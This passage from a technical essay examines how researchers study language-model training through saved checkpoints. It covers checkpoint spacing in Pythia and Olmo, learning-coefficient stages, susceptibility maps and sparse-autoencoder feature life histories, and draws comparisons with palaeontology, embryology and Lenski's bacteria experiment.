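The width of the bracket depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. The Pythia models have checkpoints at step numbers that double up to 512, then at every multiple of 1,000 steps. Counting the starting point, a run passes through 143,001 sets of parameters, and the 154 saved ones are about 0.1 per cent of them. Saving them all would be impractical for a large model. At four bytes per parameter, one copy of the 12-billion-parameter model takes 48 gigabytes, so the full run would take almost 7 petabytes.

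Suppose a structure inside the model forms after step 1,000, lasts for 300 steps and disappears. If it is equally likely to start at any step, the probability that it is present at a multiple of 1,000 steps is 300/1,000, or 0.3. Researchers who find three such structures should expect about ten to have existed. They also won't know exactly how long each one lasted. A structure that is present at step 6,000 but absent at 5,000 and 7,000 could have lasted for anywhere from 1 to 1,999 steps.

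Researchers also can't tell which of two events came first if both fall in the same gap between checkpoints. This is a small problem for two events at random points between steps 1,000 and 143,000, which share one of the 142 gaps less than 1 per cent of the time. But much of what interests researchers happens early. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined all 154 checkpoints for circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task. According to *PolyPythias*, that study observed various circuits emerging between roughly steps 1,000 and 5,000, regardless of model size. That stretch has only four gaps, so two events at random points within it have a one in four chance of sharing a gap.

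*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tracked a pattern in Pythia's attention heads that formed between roughly steps 480 and 1,900. Only two public checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall in that range.

Gaps between checkpoints also hide how fast a change happened. An ability that built up steadily over 900 steps and one that appeared in 10 steps look the same if both changes happened between the same two checkpoints. Palaeontologists have this problem on a larger scale. The last stage of the Triassic period may have lasted 7 million years, but Marshall and colleagues cite evidence that the crisis during it lasted only about 50,000 years. Spreading the extinctions over the whole stage makes their rate look about 100 times too low.

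Researchers often read fewer checkpoints than the developer saved, because every test takes computing time. For all but the smallest Pythia model, *Start Making Sense(s)* used at most 20 of the 154 saved checkpoints. To measure accuracy during training, *PolyPythias* used every checkpoint up to step 1,000, then one at step 3,000 and one every 10,000 steps after that, for a total of 27 per run. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained small classifiers to read information from the internal states of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. It used 20 checkpoints from the first stage of pre-training, between step 0 and step 1,413,814, and five for a second kind of measurement.

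The table gives the chance of catching a structure that lasts 300 steps, assuming it appears at a random point in the given stretch of training.

| Checkpoints read | Steps between checkpoints | Chance of catching the structure |
|---|---|---|
| All Pythia checkpoints, steps 0 to 512 | 1 to 256 | 1 |
| All Pythia checkpoints, steps 512 to 1,000 | 488 | 0.61 |
| All Pythia checkpoints, after step 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
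| The *PolyPythias* selection, after step 3,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| The 20 Olmo 3 checkpoints in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* | about 74,000 on average | 0.004 |

Selecting too few checkpoints can also create false clusters, much like the false extinctions in the Italian cores. The selection in *PolyPythias* includes no checkpoints between steps 3,000 and 13,000, so everything that arose in that gap first shows up at step 13,000. A chart of first appearances would have a burst there even if the events were evenly spread. Unlike a palaeontologist, a researcher who suspects this can go back and test the checkpoints in between.

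### What developers publish

For most models, the public gets no intermediate checkpoints. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely share them. In a 2023 survey of earlier model families, Biderman and colleagues listed one checkpoint per model for GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. Each figure is for the model with the fewest checkpoints in its family. Some smaller releases included more. *PolyPythias* mentions ten GPT-2 runs from 2021 with 600 intermediate checkpoints each, but also ten Llama-2-7B runs whose checkpoints remain private.

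In 2025 and 2026 several projects called themselves "fully open", which usually means publishing the data and training code along with the finished parameters. Ettinger and colleagues rank Olmo 3 against other fully open models, such as Marin and Apertus, separately from "open-weight" models such as Qwen, whose developers publish the finished parameters but not the full training data. Fully open projects still differ in which checkpoints they publish.

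The Allen Institute's Olmo models come closest to Pythia. The public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model cover the first stage of pre-training from step 0, and the institute published a separate series for the early training of its older 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Early checkpoints are valuable because models change quickly at the start of training.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD processors. Its developers published their settings, data mixtures and code, along with checkpoints from every major stage: pre-training, midtraining, an extension to longer documents, and three kinds of fine-tuning. One checkpoint per stage would be enough to show which stage introduced a behaviour, but not when in that stage it appeared.

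*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Apertus developers store "major" intermediate checkpoints alongside the two final models and publish the result of each post-training stage separately. Their training datasets and code are also public. Users must accept a usage policy before downloading the final models.

A transparency score may not show these differences. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers disclose about pre-training, using questions from an existing transparency index. One question is whether the developer describes every stage of training, which it can do without releasing any checkpoints. Another is whether the developer provides code that lets outsiders train and run the model, but this code doesn't have to match what the developer used internally. A developer could therefore earn both points even if outsiders can't retrace any step of the actual run.

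Even a large set of checkpoints usually lacks other parts of the record, such as the optimiser's state, which people don't need if they only want to run the model.

A list of datasets also leaves out the exact order of the data, because the training software shuffles the documents and packs them into sequences. *PolyPythias* points out that a different seed changes the sequences themselves, since the software packs the documents differently. Its release therefore includes the shuffled data for each new run. Biderman and colleagues published a tool that reconstructs every Pythia batch, so readers can recover what each model trained on even at steps with no saved checkpoint.

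They used this order to test whether a passage's position in training affects how likely a model is to memorise it, and found that it made no difference. Memorised passages were scattered through the run like events in a Poisson process, which happen independently and at a constant average rate. Strauss and Sadler assumed the same pattern for fossils, but the Italian molluscs did not show it.

The saved record also leaves out gradients, although researchers can recalculate them at any saved step if they have the parameters and the batch. Between saved steps, they know only the sum of the updates, which is the difference between the two checkpoints, so a parameter that rose and then fell back by the same amount appears not to have moved.

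### Refilling a gap by running it again

A researcher can sometimes rerun part of a training run and save every step, whereas a palaeontologist can't make a river lay down its sediment again. In principle, this requires a full checkpoint, including the optimiser's state, and the same batches, code and settings. Unlike a branch run, the rerun doesn't change any of the original training conditions. Rerunning a 1,000-step gap between Pythia checkpoints repeats 0.7 per cent of the whole run, which takes little compute for the small models.

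The rerun starts badly without the optimiser's state. Under a common setting of Adam, the average of squared gradients takes about 700 steps to lose half of its old content. If it starts from zero, rebuilding it takes up most of a 1,000-step gap between checkpoints. Starting from an earlier checkpoint gives the average time to recover, but by then the model will have diverged somewhat from its original path.

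Even with everything in place, the arithmetic may not repeat exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect its result. In the 32-bit format common in training, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. During training, thousands of processor cores contribute to the same sums, and their partial results don't always arrive in the same order. The differences are usually tiny, but they can grow because every later step builds on the altered parameters. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and a different type of processor may still round differently.

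A researcher who reruns steps 5,000 to 6,000 can compare the resulting parameters with those in the original checkpoint at step 6,000. If the two match exactly, the rerun has almost certainly recovered the missing states. If they differ by a small fraction of the distance the parameters moved over those steps, the rerun is probably a good guide to when larger changes happened, though a short-lived structure might have appeared only in the rerun. If the difference is about as large as the distance moved, the rerun is better treated as a sibling of the original run.

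Results from sibling runs suggest which findings would hold up in a rerun. *PolyPythias* compared runs that differed in both their starting parameters and their data order. Final accuracy was similar across seeds, and the analysis found only two outliers, both runs of the 410-million-parameter model whose loss had spiked. But the runs' individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A rerun from a shared checkpoint ought to stay closer than that, because it has the same starting parameters and data. Average accuracy is still likely to be more reliable than answers to particular questions.

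### Recovering the order of unlabelled checkpoints

Sometimes checkpoint files survive without their labels. In *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, Schürholt and Borth (2020) tested whether one can tell from the parameters alone which checkpoints belong to the same run and in what order they were saved. They trained two tiny networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with 1,376 parameters and the other with 2,160. They trained each design from 250 seeds and saved the parameters after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

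The researchers treated each saved copy as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A clustering program began with every point on its own and repeatedly joined the two nearest groups until 250 were left. For both designs, each group contained copies from only one run. Separate runs start far apart in such a large space and move only a short way, so their paths almost never meet. No group mixed runs even when the researchers compressed each copy to 25 numbers.

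Order was harder to recover. The method relied on a network's parameters changing a lot in the first epochs and less as the loss falls, so the copies with the largest distances between them should be the earliest. HSG-AIML's *An Investigation of the Weight Space of Neural Networks*, a summary by the research group, states that the loss has to fall steadily. For one design, a convolutional network, the method put 69 per cent of the epoch-to-epoch sequence in the right order, or 73 per cent after compression to 500 numbers. For the other, it put only 36 per cent in the right order. Schürholt and Borth noticed that the second design's parameters were still changing a good deal in the last epochs, either because the network hadn't finished learning or because the parameters were drifting without much effect on its behaviour.

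The method would need changes to work on checkpoints like Pythia's. The experiment's saved copies were one epoch apart, whereas Pythia's early checkpoints are 1, 2, 4 and more steps apart. The distance between successive checkpoints could therefore grow early in the run because more training separates them, and a program that relies on shrinking distances would put them in the wrong order. A sudden rise in the loss, like the spikes in the two outlying *PolyPythias* runs, would also break the assumption that distances shrink.

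## Describing one run in stages

Once the checkpoints of a run are in order, researchers can describe how the model changed from one to the next. Embryologists describe growth by dividing it into stages. They recognise 23 "Carnegie stages" in the first eight weeks of human development, and define each by the structures the embryo has formed because embryos of the same age have not always developed equally far. Language models have no agreed set of structures to use in this way, so a researcher first has to decide what to measure before dividing a training run into stages.

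### Stages in the shape of the loss

The loss often falls smoothly while the model's internal workings change a good deal. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how the loss responds to small changes in each checkpoint's parameters. The loss landscape is degenerate at a checkpoint if many such changes leave the loss the same. An unused parameter is the simplest case, since changing it does not affect the loss.

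The local learning coefficient puts a number on degeneracy. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a low point $w^*$ of the landscape. They consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. These settings fill a volume $V(\epsilon)$, which shrinks with the tolerance:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0$$

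The exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $c$ is a constant. Some landscapes need an extra logarithmic factor. Suppose a model has two parameters and loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The settings within the tolerance form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, and halving the tolerance halves the area. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$ instead, it is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The area then shrinks only as $\epsilon^{1/4}$, and halving the tolerance removes just 16 per cent of it. A low coefficient means there are many harmless ways to alter the model.

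The coefficient also works as a rough count of the parameters that matter. If the loss rises with the square of each of $d$ parameters, then $\lambda = d/2$. Each unused parameter lowers $\lambda$ by $1/2$, and a parameter contributes only $1/4$ if the loss rises with its fourth power. Steepness doesn't affect the coefficient, so it is the same for a loss of $100w^2$ as for $w^2$.

Nobody can calculate such a volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. A program starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps, each of which combines the gradient, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

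$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\bar\ell - \ell(w^*)\big)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss at the settings the program visited, $\ell(w^*)$ is the loss at the checkpoint, and $n\beta$ is a constant that the researchers choose. For the language model in the study, $n\beta$ was about 21.7. If wandering around a checkpoint raised the loss by 0.5 on average, the estimated coefficient would be about 11. Estimating it at every checkpoint took around 200 hours on one graphics processor, although the model had only 3 million parameters.

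The reason for expecting stages comes from a branch of Bayesian statistics called singular learning theory. A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it as data arrive. After $n$ examples, it favours the region of the landscape with the lowest value of

$$F \approx n\,\ell(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Suppose that region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B but a coefficient lower by 5. The learner stays in the simpler region A until $0.01n$ exceeds $5\log n$, which happens at about 4,170 examples. It then switches to B quite suddenly, and the coefficient jumps. Between such switches the coefficient should stay level, so Hoogland and colleagues treat a plateau in its curve as the boundary between two stages.

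Training by gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues say that the general connection between the two is not yet understood. They rely partly on an earlier study of small networks, in which both processes went through abrupt changes that were also visible in the coefficient.

In their main experiment, they trained a language model with two layers of attention heads for 50,000 steps. They smoothed the coefficient's curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the step number and marked the points where the slope came close to zero, which gave five stages. They waited until they had these stages before looking for changes in the model that might correspond to them.

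| Stage | Steps | Changes the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | The model learns to predict each token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use word order and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form, and the coefficient falls |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves sharply |
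| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | None |

The heads in LM3 and LM4 belong to the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text and "Ada" appears again, the circuit predicts "Lovelace". A previous-token head in the first layer labels every token with the one before it. An induction head in the second layer finds an earlier token labelled "Ada" and copies it. These heads began to pass information to one another during LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

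A second experiment used a model with about 50,000 parameters that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its coefficient fell for most of the run, from step 40,000 to step 320,000. Over the same period, many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the internal signals, went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The theory's standard examples involve rising coefficients, and Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the falls is an open problem.

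Four of the five stages in the language model matched changes that the researchers measured in other ways, which is decent evidence that the coefficient reflects real changes in the model. They don't claim that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in ability. In theory, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is not at one. The researchers still obtained stable estimates when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a different measure of volume, describes that pull as ad hoc for networks far from a minimum. The estimate depends partly on the strength of the pull, which the researcher has to choose.

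### Token sequences as cells

Biologists who study embryos can measure how active each gene is in a single cell, which gives a long list of numbers for each cell. A program called UMAP then maps the cells, placing those with similar lists close together. On maps of successive stages, groups of cells separate as they become different tissues. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, applied the same technique to the 3-million-parameter language model from the previous study.

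In their version, each "cell" is a token sequence, meaning a stretch of text together with the token that comes next. Its "gene expression" is a list of 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each attention head. To calculate one of them, the researchers disturb the head's parameters at random many times and record how two quantities vary. The first is the rise in the model's overall loss. The second is the loss on this particular token minus the overall loss. In simplified form, the susceptibility is

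$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\,L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\,\big]$$

where $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $w$ is the disturbed model, $L$ is the overall loss and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after text $x$. Suppose that three equally likely disturbances raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the second quantity comes to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is about −0.013. The disturbances that damage the model most are also the ones that damage this prediction, which suggests that the head helps to make it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head works against the prediction.

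Wang and colleagues mapped 260,000 token sequences at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The map looks like a long thin snake, with tokens that most heads promote at one end and tokens that most heads suppress at the other. This dimension alone accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end.

Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, the snake thickened because tokens that repeat an earlier sequence moved away from the others. The map comes from a two-stage process that can distort distances, so the researchers checked the thickening in the original numbers. Among the repeating tokens, the share of variation along the second-largest dimension had risen from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent.

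They also found a "spacing fin" that earlier studies of the model had missed. By step 9,000, some of the spaces and line breaks had split off into a separate cluster, which had rejoined the body as the fin by the end of training. The fin contains spaces that follow other spaces, and tokens further out on it have more spaces before them on average. Wang and colleagues think that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads together, but they can't fully explain how. The fin remained when they varied UMAP's main setting widely, though it isn't visible in a simpler plot of the three largest dimensions. They warn that their tokeniser, which produces many separate space tokens, probably made the fin more prominent.

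Three more models with the same design and training distribution, but different seeds, ended up with very similar maps. All of them had a fin, and the same kinds of token lay in the same regions. The heads that did the induction differed. In one model they were the first and third heads of the second layer (counting from zero), and in another the head numbered six did it. The path to the fin also differed. The cluster split off and rejoined in two of the four models, but did not split off in the same way in the other two. A biologist might compare this to related animals that reach the same adult body plan by different routes. Comparing the four seeds can show how far a shared design and shared data fix the outcome, but not whether a model of another size would have the same body plan.

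The comparison with embryos is loose in one important way, because the points on the map are token sequences, which are inputs to the model and not parts of it. An embryo's cells belong to its body and descend from one another by division, whereas the same token sequences go in at every checkpoint. The map therefore shows how the model's treatment of its data has changed. To follow parts of the model itself, researchers need a way to recognise the same parts at later checkpoints.

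### Life histories of features

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, try to do this for features, the internal patterns that respond to something in the text. They studied the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters at training steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000.

Features are hard to find because they overlap. At each token, a layer of the smaller model holds a list of 768 numbers, and most of those numbers take part in many unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to pull the features apart. It rebuilds the list $x$ from a few entries in a much larger dictionary:

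$$\hat x = b + D\,\operatorname{TopK}(a + E x)$$

The matrix $E$ gives every entry in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The matrix $D$ then adds up those 32 entries' directions, each multiplied by its score. The offsets $a$ and $b$ are constant. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers guess its meaning from the text on which it is active. The dictionaries in this study had 64 times as many entries as the list had numbers, but the researchers counted only entries active on at least 0.5 per cent of 20,000 sampled tokens.

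Each checkpoint has its own dictionary, so the researchers had to work out which entries in one correspond to entries in the next. They compared activity on the same 20,000 tokens. If $a_u(s)$ is the activity of feature $u$ on token $s$ at one checkpoint and $b_v(s)$ is that of feature $v$ at the next, the similarity is the ordinary correlation

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s \big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)\big(b_v(s)-\bar b_v\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s \big(b_v(s)-\bar b_v\big)^2}}$$

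A standard algorithm then paired features one to one to maximize total similarity, and the researchers kept the pairs with $r \geq 0.5$. They recorded an unpaired feature at the later checkpoint as a birth and one at the earlier checkpoint as a death. A chain of pairs across checkpoints forms a feature's life history.

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because one feature's activity then explains only a quarter of the variation in the other's. After two links at 0.5, the first and last features in a chain could be uncorrelated. This is less of a worry for the features that matter most in the study, whose activity at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with their activity at the end. Rare features are a bigger problem, because a dictionary may fail to find one again, which would be falsely recorded as a death. Training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint and pairing their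 features would show how often this happens, since every birth or death between them would be an error.

#### The fall in the birth rate

Stecher and colleagues report that births per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps. They count a birth once for every sampled token on which the new feature is active. By this count, the larger model had 1,414,000 births in the first 1,000 steps and 287,000 in the next 9,000, a 44-fold fall from 1,414 per step to 32. The smaller model's rate fell 75-fold.

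Part of the 44-fold fall in the birth rate depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. In the larger model, the number of births fell about fivefold from the first window to the second, and the other factor of nine comes from dividing by a window nine times as long. The count misses features that appeared and disappeared within a window, and a longer window can contain more of them, so the true fall may be smaller. Births very probably did slow down, but the study has no snapshot between steps 0 and 1,000, so it can't show whether they slowed gradually or suddenly, or at which step. Pythia's public checkpoints from the first 512 steps could help answer this.

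The random starting network is also an odd baseline because it already has active features. In the smaller model, the autoencoders found 3,327 of them at step 0 and 2,408 at the end of training. About a third of the long-lived features were weakly active at step 0. The researchers suggest that early training partly amplifies structure that was there by chance.

#### The persistent carriers

The study's main claim is about "persistent carriers", features whose chain appears in at least four of the six snapshots after step 0. The smaller model had 51 and the larger had 49. By step 1,000, 73 per cent of the smaller model's persistent carriers and 59 per cent of the larger model's were present, and Stecher and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a "scaffold" in the first 1 per cent of training.

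The rule favours early features. One that first appears at step 40,000 can still be in four snapshots, but one that first appears later can be in three at most, however important it becomes. Stricter rules favour early features even more, since a feature in all six snapshots must be present at step 1,000. In the smaller model, the share of carriers present by step 1,000 rose to 86 per cent when five snapshots were required and 100 per cent when six were. The researchers find this reassuring, but the number of early carriers was 37 under every version of the rule, and the percentage rose only because the total fell from 51 to 43 to 37.

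Survival rates provide better evidence, since the rule doesn't affect them. In the smaller model, 43 per cent of the features active on the widest range of tokens at step 1,000 lasted until the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of the narrowest. The larger model showed a similar pattern. Some of that gap may come from the matching, because a feature active on few tokens gives a less reliable correlation.

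A predictor based on activity at step 1,000 was also moderately successful, ranking a future carrier above another feature about 80 per cent of the time. But carriers are so rare that only four of its 37 most confident choices in the smaller model were correct, which is about nine times the rate expected by chance.

#### What happens when the carriers are removed

The researchers then removed all the carriers at once, across four layers, and measured how much the loss rose. For comparison, they removed a similar number of "short-lived" features, which held the same position in the hierarchy of broad and narrow features but appeared in fewer than four snapshots. They also removed a group of "narrow" features that contained no other features. The loss is in nats (natural-log units), and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

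| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M model | Rise in loss, 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 [0.51, 1.26] | 0.52 [0.48, 0.56] |
| Short-lived features | 0.57 [0.27, 0.90] | 0.14 [0.12, 0.17] |
| Narrow features | −0.01 [−0.17, 0.12] | 0.24 [0.23, 0.26] |

A rise of 0.90 nats multiplies the typical probability of the right token by about 0.41, which is serious damage. In the smaller model, though, the intervals for carriers and short-lived features overlap from 0.51 to 0.90, so it is uncertain from these figures whether a long life adds anything. The overlap doesn't prove that the two groups are equal, and an interval for the difference would be a better test because both removals used the same text. In the larger model, removing carriers clearly did more damage than removing either comparison group. The ranking of the comparison groups didn't replicate, since removing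 narrow features was harmless in the smaller model but did more damage than removing short-lived ones in the larger.

Two further results complicate the idea of a scaffold. In the smaller model, 19 carriers respond to things like broken character codes and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91, with a very wide interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which respond to recognisable things such as sentence openings, raised it by 0.001.

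For the other result, Stecher and colleagues kept the finished model's carriers but gave each one the direction it had at step 1,000. This did slightly more damage (0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger) than removing the carriers. The pattern of when the carriers are active seems to settle early, while their effect on the rest of the network depends on later training. The carriers are a little like an organ that forms in the right place long before it works.

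### Four inferences from biology

Besides dependency, vestigial structures and side effects, Saphra's essay in The Gradient lists competition, in which one trait grows at the expense of another. Each of the four can apply to a structure in a network, but each requires different evidence from checkpoints.

A claim that one structure depends on an earlier one requires at least one checkpoint that has the earlier structure but not the later one. The order should also recur across seeds, and if the earlier structure forms late in a run, the later one should too. The induction circuit meets the first requirement, since its heads started working together before in-context learning improved. The order also has a mechanical explanation, because induction heads search for labels that previous-token heads add to the tokens. Order alone would be weak evidence. The same model learned common pairs of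 tokens before it learned induction, but pairs may just be easier to learn. Testing whether the earlier structure is a prerequisite or only easier to learn requires retraining the model while preventing that structure from forming.

Stecher and colleagues report that during the first 1,000 steps, births come before features broaden. But their snapshots give only one transition in that window, and at least two are needed to see one kind of event follow another.

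A vestigial structure has lost its function, so a researcher has to show that it once had one. This requires reliably identifying the same structure at two or more checkpoints and finding that its removal does damage at the earlier one but not at the later one. Such leftovers are plausible in networks because a parameter that has no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so training doesn't change it except through weight decay, a common setting that slowly shrinks all parameters. Stecher and colleagues measured the damage from removing their carriers at successive checkpoints. In the smaller model the damage grew over training, apart from a dip at step 120,000, whereas the damage from removing a vestige would fall to zero.

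Saphra's example of competition is an animal with a strong sense of smell that relies less on its eyes and loses sharpness of vision. If two abilities compete in a model, one should decline across checkpoints as the other rises, and both should draw on the same limited resource, such as the same attention heads. Crossing curves are not enough to establish competition, because so many things rise or fall during training that some curves will cross by chance. The small model that inferred linear rules is a possible case, since it lost accuracy on unusually large inputs while it improved on ordinary ones. The two abilities might have competed for parameters, or the model might have dropped one that its training data rarely required. If they competed for parameters, a larger model trained on the same data should lose less accuracy on large inputs.

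As an example of a side effect, Saphra mentions junk DNA, which makes up most of the human genome without influencing the body. Calling a structure a side effect means claiming that it never had a function, so removing it should do no harm at any checkpoint. A test on the finished model can't distinguish a side effect from a vestige. Even tests on every saved checkpoint can miss a function, since a structure may have been useful only between two of them.

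Removing one feature at a time can also mislead researchers. When Stecher and colleagues did this, broad and narrow features looked equally important, and the difference appeared only when they removed whole groups. A network often has several parts that can do the same job, so each can look useless while the others remain.

### Where "stage" misleads

Embryologists identify a Carnegie stage by a shared list of structures, but "stage" has no such fixed meaning in research on training. For Hoogland and colleagues, a stage is the interval between two plateaus of one curve. Stecher and colleagues divide training into "phases" bounded by the checkpoints they chose to read, so the first boundary falls at step 1,000 because there is a snapshot there. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, saved a model 150 times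 as it learned an invented grammar. They use "stage" both for any saved copy and for three frames of an animation, at steps 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000, that they singled out as critical.

Even for one structure in one model, the stage boundaries depend on the measure used. Wang and colleagues compare several ways of dating the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model.

| Measure | When the circuit seems to form |
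|---|---|
| How strongly the induction heads read from the previous-token heads | Gradually from about step 2,000, with a sharp change of pace near 8,500 |
| Susceptibilities of tokens that repeat an earlier sequence | Slowly from about step 2,000, then rapidly from shortly before 10,000 |
| Attention to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and the score for in-context learning | Mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000 |
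| Plateaus of the local learning coefficient | Two stages, from step 6,500 to 8,500 and from 8,500 to 17,000 |

These measures are compatible because the connection between the heads developed before the behaviour. "The circuit formed at step 8,500" and "the circuit formed between steps 2,000 and 17,000" can both be reasonable descriptions. It is similarly hard to date the formation of an embryo's heart, which begins to beat before all its chambers have separated.

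A stage may look uneventful only because of the tests chosen. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in LM5, which covers about two thirds of the run, but the spacing fin made its second connection to the body of the snake during those steps. Similarly, the last layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model went from 612 active features to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the loss on held-out text kept falling. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data barely changed the number of active features it found at the end, so the collapse doesn't seem to be an artifact of the autoencoder. The corresponding layer of the larger model showed no such collapse.

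How researchers find a boundary between stages can matter as much as what they measure. Real curves rarely become exactly level, so researchers count any slope below some threshold as a plateau. Which points qualify then depends on whether the horizontal axis shows steps or their logarithm, although an exact plateau falls at the same step on both. A slow change late in training looks steeper on a logarithmic axis, so the choice of axis may make a late stage appear or vanish.

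Developers can also create stages through the training schedule. Lau and colleagues note that the local learning coefficient depends on the distribution of the data. When they trained an image classifier, a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) all led to lower estimates of the coefficient. So a developer who changes the data or the learning rate partway through a run could produce a bend or a plateau in the curve, whether or not the model was about to change by itself. The Olmo 3 models, for example, moved from general text to data rich in mathematics and code. If a model's mathematical ability rose just after such a switch, the timing would reflect the developer's plan more than any natural order of learning.

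Some stages in animals also depend on outside conditions. Many insects become dormant when the days grow shorter, and someone who raised them only outdoors might take dormancy for a fixed part of their growth. Keeping some of them under constant light would test this. For a training run, a researcher can first plot the training schedule next to the measured curve and check whether the stage boundaries coincide with changes of data or learning rate. If they do, moving that change to a different step will show whether the stage moves with it.

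## Testing an explanation by restarting training

Moving a change of data to a different step requires training the model again from a saved checkpoint. Fossils and embryos can't be restarted this way. The closest biological counterpart is the frozen but still living bacteria from an evolution experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. Those bacteria evolved, whereas a training run is more like growth, but restarting either one tests whether the starting point had already made a later outcome likely.

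### Replaying evolution from a freezer

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past, erasing everything after that point and letting it run again. He expected any replay to follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken", because early chance events would change everything that came later. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, contrasts this with the view of another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, who cites the many cases of convergence as evidence that natural selection leaves organisms only a few good solutions.

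Biologists can rerun evolution in a laboratory population, though not on a whole planet. Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can restart evolution from them.

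The medium contains a little glucose and much more citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population used the citrate, although each had gone through billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, about 0.5 per cent of the cells in one population were growing weakly on it. After generation 33,000 the flask turned cloudy as cells that grew better on citrate multiplied.

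*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) considered two explanations for how this population came to use citrate. The change might have depended on one extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or the population might have accumulated earlier mutations that made the final step possible. If the mutation was merely rare, revived cells from any generation should be equally likely to produce citrate users, but if earlier mutations mattered, cells from late generations should do so more often.

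The researchers revived single cells from up to 14 points in the population's history, from the ancestor to generation 32,500, and replayed evolution from them in three experiments.

| Replay experiment | Replays | Citrate users | Generation of the revived cells that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flasks, as in the original experiment, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) |
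| Citrate plates, for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 |
| Citrate plates with many more cells, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) |

The 852 replays from cells from before generation 20,000 produced no citrate users, while the other 2,360 produced 17. Blount tested each experiment by shuffling its results a million times. In the flasks, the successful cells came from generation 31,750 on average, compared with 24,917 for all the revived cells. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0085). The largest experiment gave the weakest result (p = 0.08), mainly because one cell from generation 20,000 accounted for two of its eight citrate users. Together, the three experiments make the rare-mutation explanation very unlikely (p < 0.0001).

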